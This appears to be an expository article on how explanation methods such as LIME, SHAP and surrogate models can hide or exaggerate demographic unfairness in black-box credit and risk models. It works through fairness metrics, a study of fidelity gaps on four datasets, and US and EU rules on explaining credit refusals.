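# How Explanation Methods Hide or Worsen Group Unfairness in Black-Box Models

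## Group fairness and the two kinds of explanation

A lender that decides loan applications with a machine-learning model may have to show a regulator or its customers that the model treats women fairly. The model is often a black box, meaning that the lender can see its inputs and outputs but nobody can directly read how one leads to the other. A common response is to offer an explanation, such as a chart that gives most of the weight to income and existing debt and almost none to sex. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani et al., 2022) notes that regulators justify the notices explaining credit refusals on the grounds that they prevent discrimination. Researchers have also been hopeful. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer et al., 2023) sorted the claims in 175 articles into seven types, including claims that explanations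 let people report on a model's fairness, trace unfairness to its source and reduce it. Many of the claims were vague about which kind of fairness they meant and how an explanation would achieve it.

The lender's chart leaves three questions open: whether the model treats women worse than men, whether the chart would show this if it did, and whether the chart describes the model well for men but badly for women, which would give female applicants a poorer account of why they were refused. A good answer to one question doesn't settle the other two. Women are the protected group here, meaning people who share an attribute, such as sex or race, on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect.

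### Measuring unequal outcomes

Deck and colleagues point out that counting decisions by group is enough to check for unequal outcomes, so no explanation is needed. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, and assume for now that it knows who would repay.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 40 | 60 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 32 | 48 |
| Would default | 60 | 40 |
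| Would default, and the model approves | 6 | 8 |
| All approvals | 38 | 56 |

Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of each group. Across 200 decisions, this model approves 38% of women and 56% of men, so it fails the test with a demographic parity gap of 18 percentage points. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed two measures that take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among the people who would repay. The model meets this requirement because it approves 32 of the 40 women and 48 of the 60 men who would repay, or 80% of each. Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among the people who would default. The model fails this test because it approves 10% of the women and 20% of the men who would default.

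The measures disagree because the groups differ in their base rate, the share who would in fact repay. A group's approval rate is a weighted average:

approval rate = base rate × t + (1 − base rate) × f

where t is the approval rate among people who would repay and f the rate among people who would default. If t and f are the same for both groups, as equalized odds requires, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

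demographic parity gap = difference in base rates × (t − f).

If the lender meets equalized odds by approving only 4 of the 40 men who would default, t is 0.8 and f is 0.1 for everyone, but a gap in approval rates of 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 points, remains. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves that both conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or t equals f. A model with t equal to f approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate, so it is no better than a lottery at telling them apart.

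Their invented mortgage example illustrates the tradeoff. A third of experienced workers repay on time, compared with a tenth of young workers. A model that approves 30% of all applicants, whether or not they would repay, satisfies every measure but turns away 70% of the reliable borrowers. A more accurate model with equal error rates for both groups approves 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young workers. Forcing both approval rates to 30% while still approving 70% of reliable borrowers in each group means approving 10% of the experienced workers who would default and 26% of the young workers who would.

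A similar conflict arises with risk scores. A score is calibrated if, among people with a score of 30%, about 30% turn out to have the predicted outcome. A second criterion is that people with the same true outcome get the same average score in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can meet this criterion and be calibrated within each group only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The result bears on the dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups, which is compatible with the critics' finding.

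A lender cannot work out by arithmetic which measure it ought to meet. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity lets a lender choose carefully among men and carelessly among women so long as the percentages match. They also object that it rules out even a perfect predictor, which in the table would approve 40 women and 60 men. Equalized odds is hard to check in practice because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, whereas demographic parity requires only the decisions and the applicants' groups. Studies of explanations often use demographic parity for a related reason. Some explanation methods probe the model with artificial cases, and an artificial applicant has no repayment record, as Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) explain in *SoK*, a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy.

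### Unequal outcomes and the use of sex in the decision

None of these measures depends on how the model reaches its decisions. Two different models could produce the table above. One might take points off every woman's score. The other might not receive the applicant's sex but use income, which is lower among the women who applied. Deleting the sex column therefore does not guarantee equal approval rates. It does not even guarantee that the model ignores sex, because other inputs can serve as proxies for it.

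Conversely, a model can reach equal outcomes by treating groups differently. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe two hypothetical loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. Both get the loan, but the model penalises debt more heavily for one and rewards income more generously for the other.

A chart of input weights is evidence about how a model uses its inputs. If a regulator asks why a lender approves 38% of women and 56% of men, a small bar next to "sex" does not explain the gap, though a good explanation might help the lender find which inputs produce it.

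### Explanations computed after training

A post-hoc explanation is computed for a model that has already been trained. One way to produce such an explanation is to build a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the black box and that people read as its explanation. The lender runs past applications through the black box, records the decisions, and fits a short decision tree or list of rules to those decisions rather than to the repayment records. A single surrogate that covers all applicants is called a global surrogate.

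LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a surrogate around a single case. To explain one woman's refusal, it generates many variants of her application by switching parts of it off, obtains the black box's score for each variant, and gives more weight to variants that resemble the original. It then fits a small linear model to the weighted scores. Formally, it chooses the simple model g that minimises

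L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, π is the closeness weighting, L is the weighted squared difference between the scores of f and g, and Ω is a penalty on complexity, in practice often a cap on the number of features. The coefficients of g are the explanation. They describe the model's behaviour near this applicant and may be wrong about others. The cap matters for fairness as well: a list of five features leaves out the sixth, even if the sixth is sex.

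Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a different starting point for SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Let v(S) be the average prediction for applicants who share this applicant's values on the set of features S. With n features in all, feature i receives the Shapley value

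φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in the average prediction when i becomes known, and the first is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose a model uses only income and debt, and the average applicant scores 50. Applicants with this woman's income average 65, those with her level of debt average 40, and she scores 45. If income is revealed first, it gets +15 and debt gets −20. If debt is revealed first, it gets −10 and income gets +5. Averaging over the two orders gives +10 for income and −15 for debt, which add up to −5, the difference between her score and the average. SHAP's attributions always sum to the prediction minus a baseline, which here is the average prediction.

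The credits assigned to a model's inputs add up correctly whatever baseline the analyst picks, but each input's credit can change greatly. Suppose a model adds up independent inputs and takes 10 points off every woman's score. Each input's credit is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline average. A woman's sex therefore receives −5 against a pool that is half female, −10 against men only, and zero against women only, although the model's penalty is the same each time. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) identify a second such choice, which is how to fill in features that the calculation counts as absent. If the analyst uses values typical of similar people, a model that ignores sex can still show credit for sex, because knowing that an applicant is a woman changes the income one expects. That credit disappears if the filled-in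 values don't depend on the applicant's known features. The two versions agree only when the features are statistically independent of one another, which is rare in data about people. Results also differ between attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

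### Explanations trained together with the model

A jointly trained explanation comes from a part of the system that learns alongside the predictor. In a selector-predictor network, one component selects some words from a text and another makes the prediction from those words alone. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the answer from them. A hybrid model sends some cases to readable rules and the rest to a black box. A language model can write a decision and the reasons for it in the same text, although reasons it writes after the decision are much like post-hoc explanations.

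LIME and SHAP don't change a model's predictions, so when they fail, they describe the model wrongly. Building an explanation into the model restricts how it can decide, which may change outcomes such as who gets a loan.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge explanations by at least three standards. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's predictions match those of the black box. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures it most simply as the percentage of cases on which the two models agree, and the fidelity gap is the difference in that percentage between groups. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, or how well it agrees with the reasons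 they would give. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

An explanation can do well on two of these and badly on the third. Suppose the black box approves men who earn more than 30,000 and women who earn more than 40,000, and the surrogate has one rule, "approve anyone above 35,000". If 5% of the men earn between 30,000 and 35,000 and 5% of the women between 35,000 and 40,000, the surrogate matches the black box on 95% of each group, so its fidelity is high and its fidelity gap is zero. Loan officers would find it plausible, since income is a proper reason to grant or refuse credit. But it is unfaithful because it leaves out the model's use of sex.

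A faithful explanation can look absurd and still expose a real defect in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on new examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A reader who scored explanations by plausibility would have given this one a low score.

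Fidelity can be measured by counting. Faithfulness is harder to establish, and researchers often test it by removing the inputs that an explanation names and checking whether the prediction changes. Plausibility is a tempting substitute for faithfulness because researchers can measure it by asking people. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that language models whose written explanations GPT-4o rated as more plausible also tended to score higher on faithfulness. However, the sample was small, and a tendency across models does not show that the reasons given in any single refusal are faithful.

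### Masking and amplification

Masking occurs when an explanation shows less group unfairness than the model has. The one-rule surrogate is an example. If half of each sex earns more than 35,000, the surrogate approves 50% of men and 50% of women, while the black box approves 55% of men and 45% of women. The surrogate hides this 10-point gap, even though it is equally accurate for both groups, because its errors disadvantage men and favour women.

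This can happen without anyone intending it, but a lender could also do it deliberately. LIME and some versions of SHAP query the model on artificial applications, and Datta and colleagues point to work in which researchers trained models to hide discrimination from both methods. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that no method that only queries a model can certify that it reasons fairly, because a discriminating model can be built to respond to an auditor's queries exactly as a fair one would. Their argument depends on the auditor's queries differing from the cases the model is used on. It is a strong reason to distrust explanations from a lender with something to hide, but a weaker one if the lender is honest. It does not undermine the approval counts, provided they come from real decisions.

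Amplification has two senses. In the first, an explanation shows more group unfairness than the model has. Suppose a black box uses many inputs and approves half of the men and half of the women, but its surrogate is limited to one rule, which approves anyone who works full time. If 60% of the male applicants and 40% of the female applicants work full time, the surrogate shows a 20-point gap in approval rates, while the model has none. Ferry and colleagues report the same kind of error in published work, where explanations of a fair model's decisions wrongly relied on sensitive features.

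In the second sense, producing or using explanations makes outcomes more unequal. A model that must decide from a few selected words or named concepts may lose information that it needed more for one group than for another. Loan officers who read an explanation before each final decision may also overrule the model's refusals more readily for men than for women. The lender's approvals would then become more unequal even though the gap in the model's own decisions stayed the same, so detecting the increase would require counting the final decisions.

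## Surrogate models on four datasets: why an explanation can look fairer than the model

A surrogate can misstate a model's demographic parity gap without anyone intending it. Balagopalan and colleagues derived an equation for the size of the misstatement. Write B(x) for the black box's decision on person x, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and E(x) for the surrogate's decision on the same person. The surrogate's signed error is

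e(x) = E(x) − B(x).

It is +1 when the surrogate approves someone the model refused, −1 when it refuses someone the model approved, and 0 when the two agree. Averaged over all the men, this means that the surrogate's approval rate for men equals the model's rate plus the mean signed error among men. The same holds for women, and subtracting one group from the other leaves

surrogate's parity gap − model's parity gap = mean signed error for men − mean signed error for women.

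The equation is exact for any surrogate and any group sizes. It also holds if B and E are probabilities, although the gap is then a difference in average scores rather than approval rates.

Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a gap of 20 points. Four surrogates might imitate it as follows.

| Surrogate's errors | Men approved | Women approved | Gap shown | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
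| None | 60 | 40 | 20 points | 100% |
| Approves 10 women the model refused | 60 | 50 | 10 points | 95% |
| Refuses 10 women the model approved | 60 | 30 | 30 points | 95% |
| In each group, approves 5 people the model refused and refuses 5 it approved | 60 | 40 | 20 points | 90% |

The surrogate that wrongly approves 10 women masks half of the model's gap, while the one that wrongly refuses 10 women amplifies it, showing more unfairness than the model has. Both agree with the model on every man and on 90% of women, so they have the same fidelity and fidelity gap. The least accurate surrogate shows the gap correctly because its errors cancel within each group.

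A surrogate can misstate the model's unfairness even when its fidelity is equal across groups, as the one-rule income surrogate described earlier shows. Only the signed errors reveal whether it does. Balagopalan and colleagues use "fidelity gap" for differences in several measures of agreement, including signed error, but their theorem covers only differences in signed error.

### Fairness preservation

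The theorem builds on an idea from Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?* They call an explanation fairness-preserving if a chosen fairness measure differs by no more than a small tolerance between the model's predictions and the surrogate's. For individuals, they also propose that if changing only a person's group changes the model's prediction, the explanation should change to match.

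Their example is a model that gives a positive prediction to members of one group who score above 5 on some input and to members of the other who score above 6. A surrogate with a single threshold has to compromise, as in the income example, and it fits the larger group better. When the group with the higher threshold made up 27% of the population, LIME's threshold was close to 5. The explanation was therefore accurate for the majority but showed positive predictions for minority members between 5 and 6, whom the model had rejected. If a positive prediction means approval, nearly all the errors favour the minority, so the explanation hides the model's harsher treatment of them.

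Imitation can shift a parity gap in larger systems too. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) studied distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to copy a large "teacher". A setting called temperature softens the teacher's probabilities before the student copies them. At high temperatures, the student could end up fairer than its teacher on demographic parity and equalized odds. That is welcome if the student replaces the teacher, but a student used to explain the teacher would mask the teacher's unfairness. Explanations can also be made misleading on purpose, which Ferry and colleagues, among others, call "fairwashing".

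### A bound for auditors

Someone who knows how often a surrogate disagrees with the model, but not in which direction, can still limit the damage. Within a group, the mean signed error cannot be larger in size than the share of people on whom the two disagree, because each disagreement contributes +1 or −1. Therefore

|surrogate's parity gap − model's parity gap| ≤ disagreement rate for men + disagreement rate for women.

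Suppose a lender publishes a surrogate with a 5-point gap in favour of men and reports that the surrogate's predictions differ from the model's for 3% of men and 6% of women. The model's gap is then between 14 points in favour of men and 4 points in favour of women. It reaches either extreme only if all the surrogate's errors for men go in one direction and all its errors for women go in the other.

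An overall fidelity figure gives much weaker protection against a surrogate that hides a gap between groups when one group is small. If a model approves 60% of 900 men and 40% of 100 women, a surrogate that copies every decision but approves 20 more women shows no gap and still matches the model on 98% of cases. This is the highest fidelity possible for a surrogate with no gap. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that if a classifier approves two groups at equal rates, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. The theorem also applies when the model's decisions replace the true outcomes, so a surrogate that completely hides a 20-point gap must have disagreement rates that add up to at least 20 points. Its fidelity can therefore be at most 90% when the groups are equally large, but up to 98% when one group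 is a tenth of the total.

The bound applies only to the population used to measure the disagreement. *P2NIA* (2025) proves that a fairness estimate from the wrong population can be off by as much as the populations differ. It constructs an example in which the largest difference in any event's probability between the two populations is α, and the estimated parity gap is wrong by exactly α. If a lender measured disagreement on last year's applicants, its bound may therefore no longer hold.

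An auditor who can measure disagreement by group already has the model's decisions by group and could count approvals directly. The bound is more useful to outsiders, who, as Dai and colleagues point out, may have only the explanation and lack the information for a direct calculation. An auditor who can query the model gains little from building a surrogate first. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a surrogate for a hate-speech classifier needed about 500 to 750 queries to estimate the disparity between groups reliably, and the researchers decided not to use it in place of the classifier in their audit.

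### The four datasets

Balagopalan and colleagues measured how well ordinary surrogates perform on four standard datasets. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 (48,842 people), whether a law student passes the bar exam (20,427), whether a patient dies in intensive care (21,139) and whether a defendant reoffends (6,150). For each dataset, the researchers trained two black boxes, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer, and withheld sex or race from every model. They used 50% of the data to train the black boxes, 30% to train the explanations, and 10% each for tuning and testing.

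They then explained each black box with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates: a shallow decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. The results below are for the neural networks, in percentage points, averaged over five runs. The law school figures are also averaged over all ten pairs of five racial groups.

| Prediction | Groups | Network's parity gap | Tree: fidelity gap | Tree: signed-error gap | LIME: fidelity gap | LIME: signed-error gap |
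|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Sex | 16.1 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 20.6 | 0.8 |
| Bar passage | Race | 13.7 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Reoffending | Race | 21.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

By the equation above, the tree misstates the network's parity gap by the amount of its own signed-error gap. On the income and reoffending data, where the network treats the groups very differently, the tree is off by about a point, so a reader would still see most of the unfairness. On the law school data, the error is about a third of the parity gap. On the intensive care data, it is nearly as large as the parity gap itself, so a tree could show almost no difference between the sexes or about twice the true difference, depending on the direction of the error. These trees, which were not built to mislead, would not have hidden a large gap,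 but they were unreliable for telling whether a small one existed.

Fidelity gaps were mostly smaller when the black box was a logistic regression rather than a neural network. With logistic regression, the largest gap was 2.4 points for LIME and 0.9 for the additive model. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that LIME's gaps were smaller because its linear surrogates resemble a logistic regression more than a neural network. The tree surrogate is structured differently from a logistic regression, and its gap on the income data rose from 3.4 points with the neural network to 4.5 with the logistic regression.

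### The headline figures

The paper's summary reports fidelity gaps between groups of up to 7%, and fidelity for disadvantaged groups as much as 21% below the average. MIT News' *In bias we trust?* links the 7% to racial groups in the law school data, where the mean gap between pairs of groups was 7.3 points for the additive model and 7.4 for the tree. LIME's gap there was 6.6 points on a different measure, AUROC, which is the chance that the surrogate scores a random person the model approved above a random person it refused, so it doesn't depend on a cut-off. The 21% is how far LIME's accuracy for the worst-served racial group in the same data falls below its average. The 20.6 in the table is a different figure, the gap between men and women in the income data in how often LIME and the network fall on the same side of a 0.5 cut-off.

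The 20.6-point gap reflects lower fidelity for men. On the same data, LIME's fidelity for the worse-served sex was 6.9 points below the average. With two groups, that shortfall equals the gap between them multiplied by the other group's share of the data. Since 6.9 is a third of 20.6, the worse-served sex must make up about two thirds of the data, and in this dataset that is men. The largest group also had the worst explanations in seven of the study's 16 combinations of dataset, black box and global surrogate, so minorities do not reliably get the worse explanation.

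SHAP had no fidelity gaps when it used every feature. Its attributions sum to the prediction minus a baseline, so adding the baseline back reproduces the model's output exactly for every person. This follows from the arithmetic and is not evidence that the attributions to individual features are correct. When Balagopalan and colleagues restricted SHAP to a subset of the features, as people often do to make an explanation readable, the sum no longer matched the prediction and gaps appeared.

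On the income data, LIME has a fidelity gap of 20.6 points but a signed-error gap of only 0.8. The two can differ this much because they measure different things. LIME imitates the network's probabilities, and the signed error is the average difference between the two sets of probabilities. The fidelity gap is based on accuracy, which counts only whether two scores fall on the same side of 0.5. Suppose the network gives 25 of 100 men and 5 of 100 women a score of 0.52, while LIME gives these people 0.48 and matches the network on everyone else. LIME's decision then differs from the network's for 25% of men and 5% of women, a fidelity gap of 20 points. But its mean signed error is −0.010 for men and −0.002 for women, a gap of 0.8 points.

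In this example, LIME preserves the gap in average scores almost perfectly. But anyone who used its scores to make decisions would approve 25 fewer men and 5 fewer women, and the gap in approval rates would shrink by 20 points. If the errors near the cut-off ran in both directions, the approval gap might not change at all. The published figures don't distinguish between these cases, but they imply that LIME put at least a fifth of the men on the wrong side of the cut-off.

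A fidelity score also depends on which inputs it covers. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines disagreement as the average squared difference between surrogate and model over a stated distribution of inputs, which it notes need not be the one used to fit the surrogate. Balagopalan and colleagues scored LIME only on the real person at the centre of its artificial cases. LIME's linear surrogate can match the model closely on average across the artificial cases but poorly for the person it is supposed to explain.

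A later study suggests that the 20.6-point gap can vary even when the explanation method is still LIME and the data are the same income data. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) also applied LIME to neural networks trained on these data, but they used a deeper network and 1,000 artificial cases per explanation, compared with 5,000 in Balagopalan and colleagues' study. In their two main comparisons, the fidelity gap between the sexes was 6.7 to 8.3 points, well under half the earlier gap. The explanations again appeared to be less faithful for men.

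### Possible causes

Shorter explanations are one cause of the gap. On the intensive-care data, Balagopalan and colleagues found larger gaps when LIME and SHAP used fewer features. For trees and additive models, the gap varied less regularly with the number of features. A feature with little effect on the average prediction may matter a lot for one group, and a surrogate limited to a few features is likely to drop it.

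Unfairness in the black box is a less convincing cause. The researchers noticed the largest fidelity gaps on the income and law school data, where they considered the black boxes least fair. But the network that predicted reoffending had the largest parity gap, 21.8 points, and its explanations had small fidelity gaps. The pattern fits better if unfairness means unequal accuracy. The networks' own accuracy differed between groups by more than 11 points on the income and law school data and by less than 3 on the other two. Four datasets are too few to establish the connection, but it would make sense if surrogates were less faithful for the same people for whom the networks were less accurate.

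Mhasawade and colleagues tested several causes one at a time on 20,000 simulated people. Giving a group fewer training examples had little effect. With a network that did not receive group membership, the fidelity gap was 0.19 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5% or 50% of the training data. Unrepresentative data had a larger effect. With a network that did receive group membership, the gap was 0.18 points when the group's training examples covered the whole range of an important input, and about 4.5 points when they covered only a fifth of it.

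By far the largest gaps came from concept shift, where the same input relates to the outcome differently in each group. For example, longer working hours might raise men's incomes more than women's. Under strong concept shift, the gap reached 27.6 points for a network that did not receive group membership and 5.9 points for one that did. On the real income data, though, leaving out sex made the gap slightly smaller. Whether to include the protected attribute seems to depend on how it relates to the outcome, which a lender may not know.

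Proxies for sex and race remained in all four datasets, since Balagopalan and colleagues could predict membership of the minority group from the other features considerably better than chance. They then kept only features with no measurable information about the protected attribute. On the law school data, every model then made the same prediction for everyone, so fidelity was perfect but the explanation was useless. On the intensive-care data, ten such features remained, and the fidelity gaps of the global surrogates fell to between 0 and 0.6 points. But the black boxes now predicted death for only about 3% of patients, so a surrogate that always predicted survival would match them about 97% of the time. Such a surrogate would score no better than chance on AUROC, and on that measure the trees still had gaps of up to 6.6 points.

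### Attempts to narrow the gaps

Just Train Twice improves a model on the cases where it performs worst. Balagopalan and colleagues adapted it to LIME. They fitted the usual linear surrogate, found the artificial cases where its predictions differed from the black box's, gave those cases more weight and fitted the surrogate again. The method doesn't require group labels, which suits LIME because its artificial cases have no recorded sex or race. It reduced the AUROC gap for neural networks on three datasets but not on the reoffending data. Only the improvement on the income data was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. Gaps of one or two points remained.

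Rebalancing, which means repeating examples from smaller groups until every group is equally large, didn't reliably help decision trees. On the intensive-care data, it looked promising for the neural network but made the gap considerably larger for the logistic regression. Rebalancing the black box's own training data was no more reliable. LIME's fidelity gap fell only from 20.6 to 19.1 points on the income data. On the law school data it fell from 12.2 to 6.7, but the tree's AUROC gap rose from 5.8 to 10.8. This agrees with the simulations, in which the number of examples from each group mattered much less than whether the same rule fitted both groups.

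A third approach was to make the black box fairer before explaining it. The researchers trained new neural networks against an adversary, a second network built to identify a person's group from the first network's predictions. This reduced the parity gap from 14 to 9 points on the law school data and from 2 to 0.6 on the intensive care data. The surrogates' results, given in percentage points, depend on the measure.

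| Data and surrogate | Fidelity gap before | Fidelity gap after | AUROC gap before | AUROC gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, additive model | 7.3 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Law school, tree | 7.4 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Intensive care, additive model | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Intensive care, tree | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

The additive model improved on both measures. The trees agreed with the black box more evenly across groups but ranked people less evenly. When the researchers further reduced the law school network's parity gap, to about 1 point, the network predicted that more than 99% of students would pass. Almost any surrogate can imitate such a model, so a small fidelity gap would mean little.

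None of these remedies addresses the signed errors that determine whether a surrogate shows the right parity gap. Dai and colleagues had proposed one that does, which adds a penalty to LIME's objective equal to the difference between the model's parity gap and the surrogate's, multiplied by a weight the analyst chooses. They tried it on a neural network trained on the COMPAS data and called the results promising, but described the method as a provocation to start a conversation. In LIME, the penalty compares the two gaps among the artificial people around each applicant. Getting the gap right in each of these neighbourhoods doesn't guarantee that the explanations of real applicants, taken together, show the right gap.

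More recent methods have mainly tried to raise fidelity for everyone. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduces HF-LIME, which had significantly lower errors than LIME and another variant, LEMON, across the datasets and classifiers tested. Smaller errors in every group would tighten the auditor's bound, but the median error could also fall because of improvements in the majority group alone. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, gives another reason not to rely on overall fidelity. Surrogates that closely matched a neural network could still lose its accuracy advantage over simpler models, and in several cases they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

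Lina and Silva (2026), in *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks*, alter the training data so that a simple model trained on them behaves like a more complex one. They prove that the two models' parity gaps differ by at most a sum of terms measured separately in each group, including how far the simple model's predicted probabilities diverge from the complex model's. This bound has the same form as the auditor's. Their aim was to pass on a fair model's behaviour rather than explain it, but the same reasoning suggests training surrogates to keep disagreement low in every group and publishing each group's disagreement rate.

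### A simulated admissions office

Fidelity gaps could also affect decisions. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that people may trust a model's predictions more for some groups than for others, so the groups benefit unequally. Balagopalan and colleagues estimated the possible harm by simulating a law school admissions officer who sees a model's prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar exam, together with an explanation. The officer doesn't know the applicant's sex and admits anyone who seems likely to pass. The simulation used the following probabilities that the officer makes the correct decision.

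| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

The figures for good explanations come from an experiment in which people used LIME explanations to help them judge whether beer reviews were positive. The researchers chose the figures for poor explanations themselves, reasoning that a poor explanation might make someone doubt a correct prediction but might also expose a wrong one. They treated every low-fidelity explanation as poor, held average fidelity at 85% and set the fidelity for the two sexes as much as 15 points above and below that average.

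Larger fidelity gaps produced larger differences in how accurately the officer judged men and women. The researchers calculated that, with over 60,000 applicants a year in the United States, unequal explanations could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions. Krzysztof Gajos, a Harvard computer scientist who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that the difference of around 1 percentage point may seem small, but such differences can add up to life-changing effects.

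The assumptions largely determine that result. At the widest gap, one sex has perfect explanations and the other has explanations that match the model 70% of the time. If the model is equally accurate for both, the officer's accuracy can differ between the sexes by at most 30% of the 2.8-point advantage of a good explanation, or about 0.8 points. The 2.8 points are the difference between a figure from the beer-review experiment and one the researchers chose. Had they assumed that officers ignore poor explanations, or fail to notice that they are poor, the effect could have been smaller or absent. Because average fidelity stays fixed, a wider gap mostly moves mistakes from one sex to the other and adds few to the total. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation rests on strong assumptions and that only studies with real decision makers can test it.

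## Credit refusals: what attributions show when the protected attribute is not an input

When a lender leaves sex out of a credit model but keeps proxies for it, such as income, attributions can describe the score without any surrogate error and still not show that women score lower than men. The applicants it refuses then receive true reasons that never mention sex.

### What lenders must tell the people they refuse

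In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out lenders' duties under the Act. A lender that refuses an application must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that saying the applicant missed the qualifying score isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

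If a lender's score uses income but not sex, naming income is enough to meet the requirement to give a reason for a refusal. A man and a woman could receive identical letters even if the lender refused women twice as often. Someone who collected thousands of letters and knew each recipient's sex could compare how often income appeared in men's and women's letters, but the letters would not show how much income affected the decisions or how many people the lender approved.

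Until 2026, Regulation B dealt with group outcomes separately, through an "effects test" that NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* dates to 1977. A lender could be liable for a policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group and had no legitimate business justification, even if the policy never mentioned the group. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency removed the test in a final rule on April 22, 2026, and declared that the Act does not recognise such liability. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, says the rule took effect on July 21. It also reports that the CFPB expected some consumers to get lower prices and others to face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

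The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. This makes an attribution chart with no bar for sex more useful to a lender, because the agency no longer treats a gap in outcomes between men and women as a violation in itself.

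Disparate-impact liability survives under the Fair Housing Act, which covers residential mortgages, and under state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The article predicts that the federal change will matter most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Both the federal change and the state rules face lawsuits. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued the CFPB. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such case. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's disparate-impact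 rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. In that case, described in SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU stated in its press release that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The description must let the person understand which of their personal data the company used,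 according to a summary by Malta's data protection commissioner, the IDPC. A customer could therefore learn that a company used her income and not her sex, but she would not learn how its scores differed between men and women.

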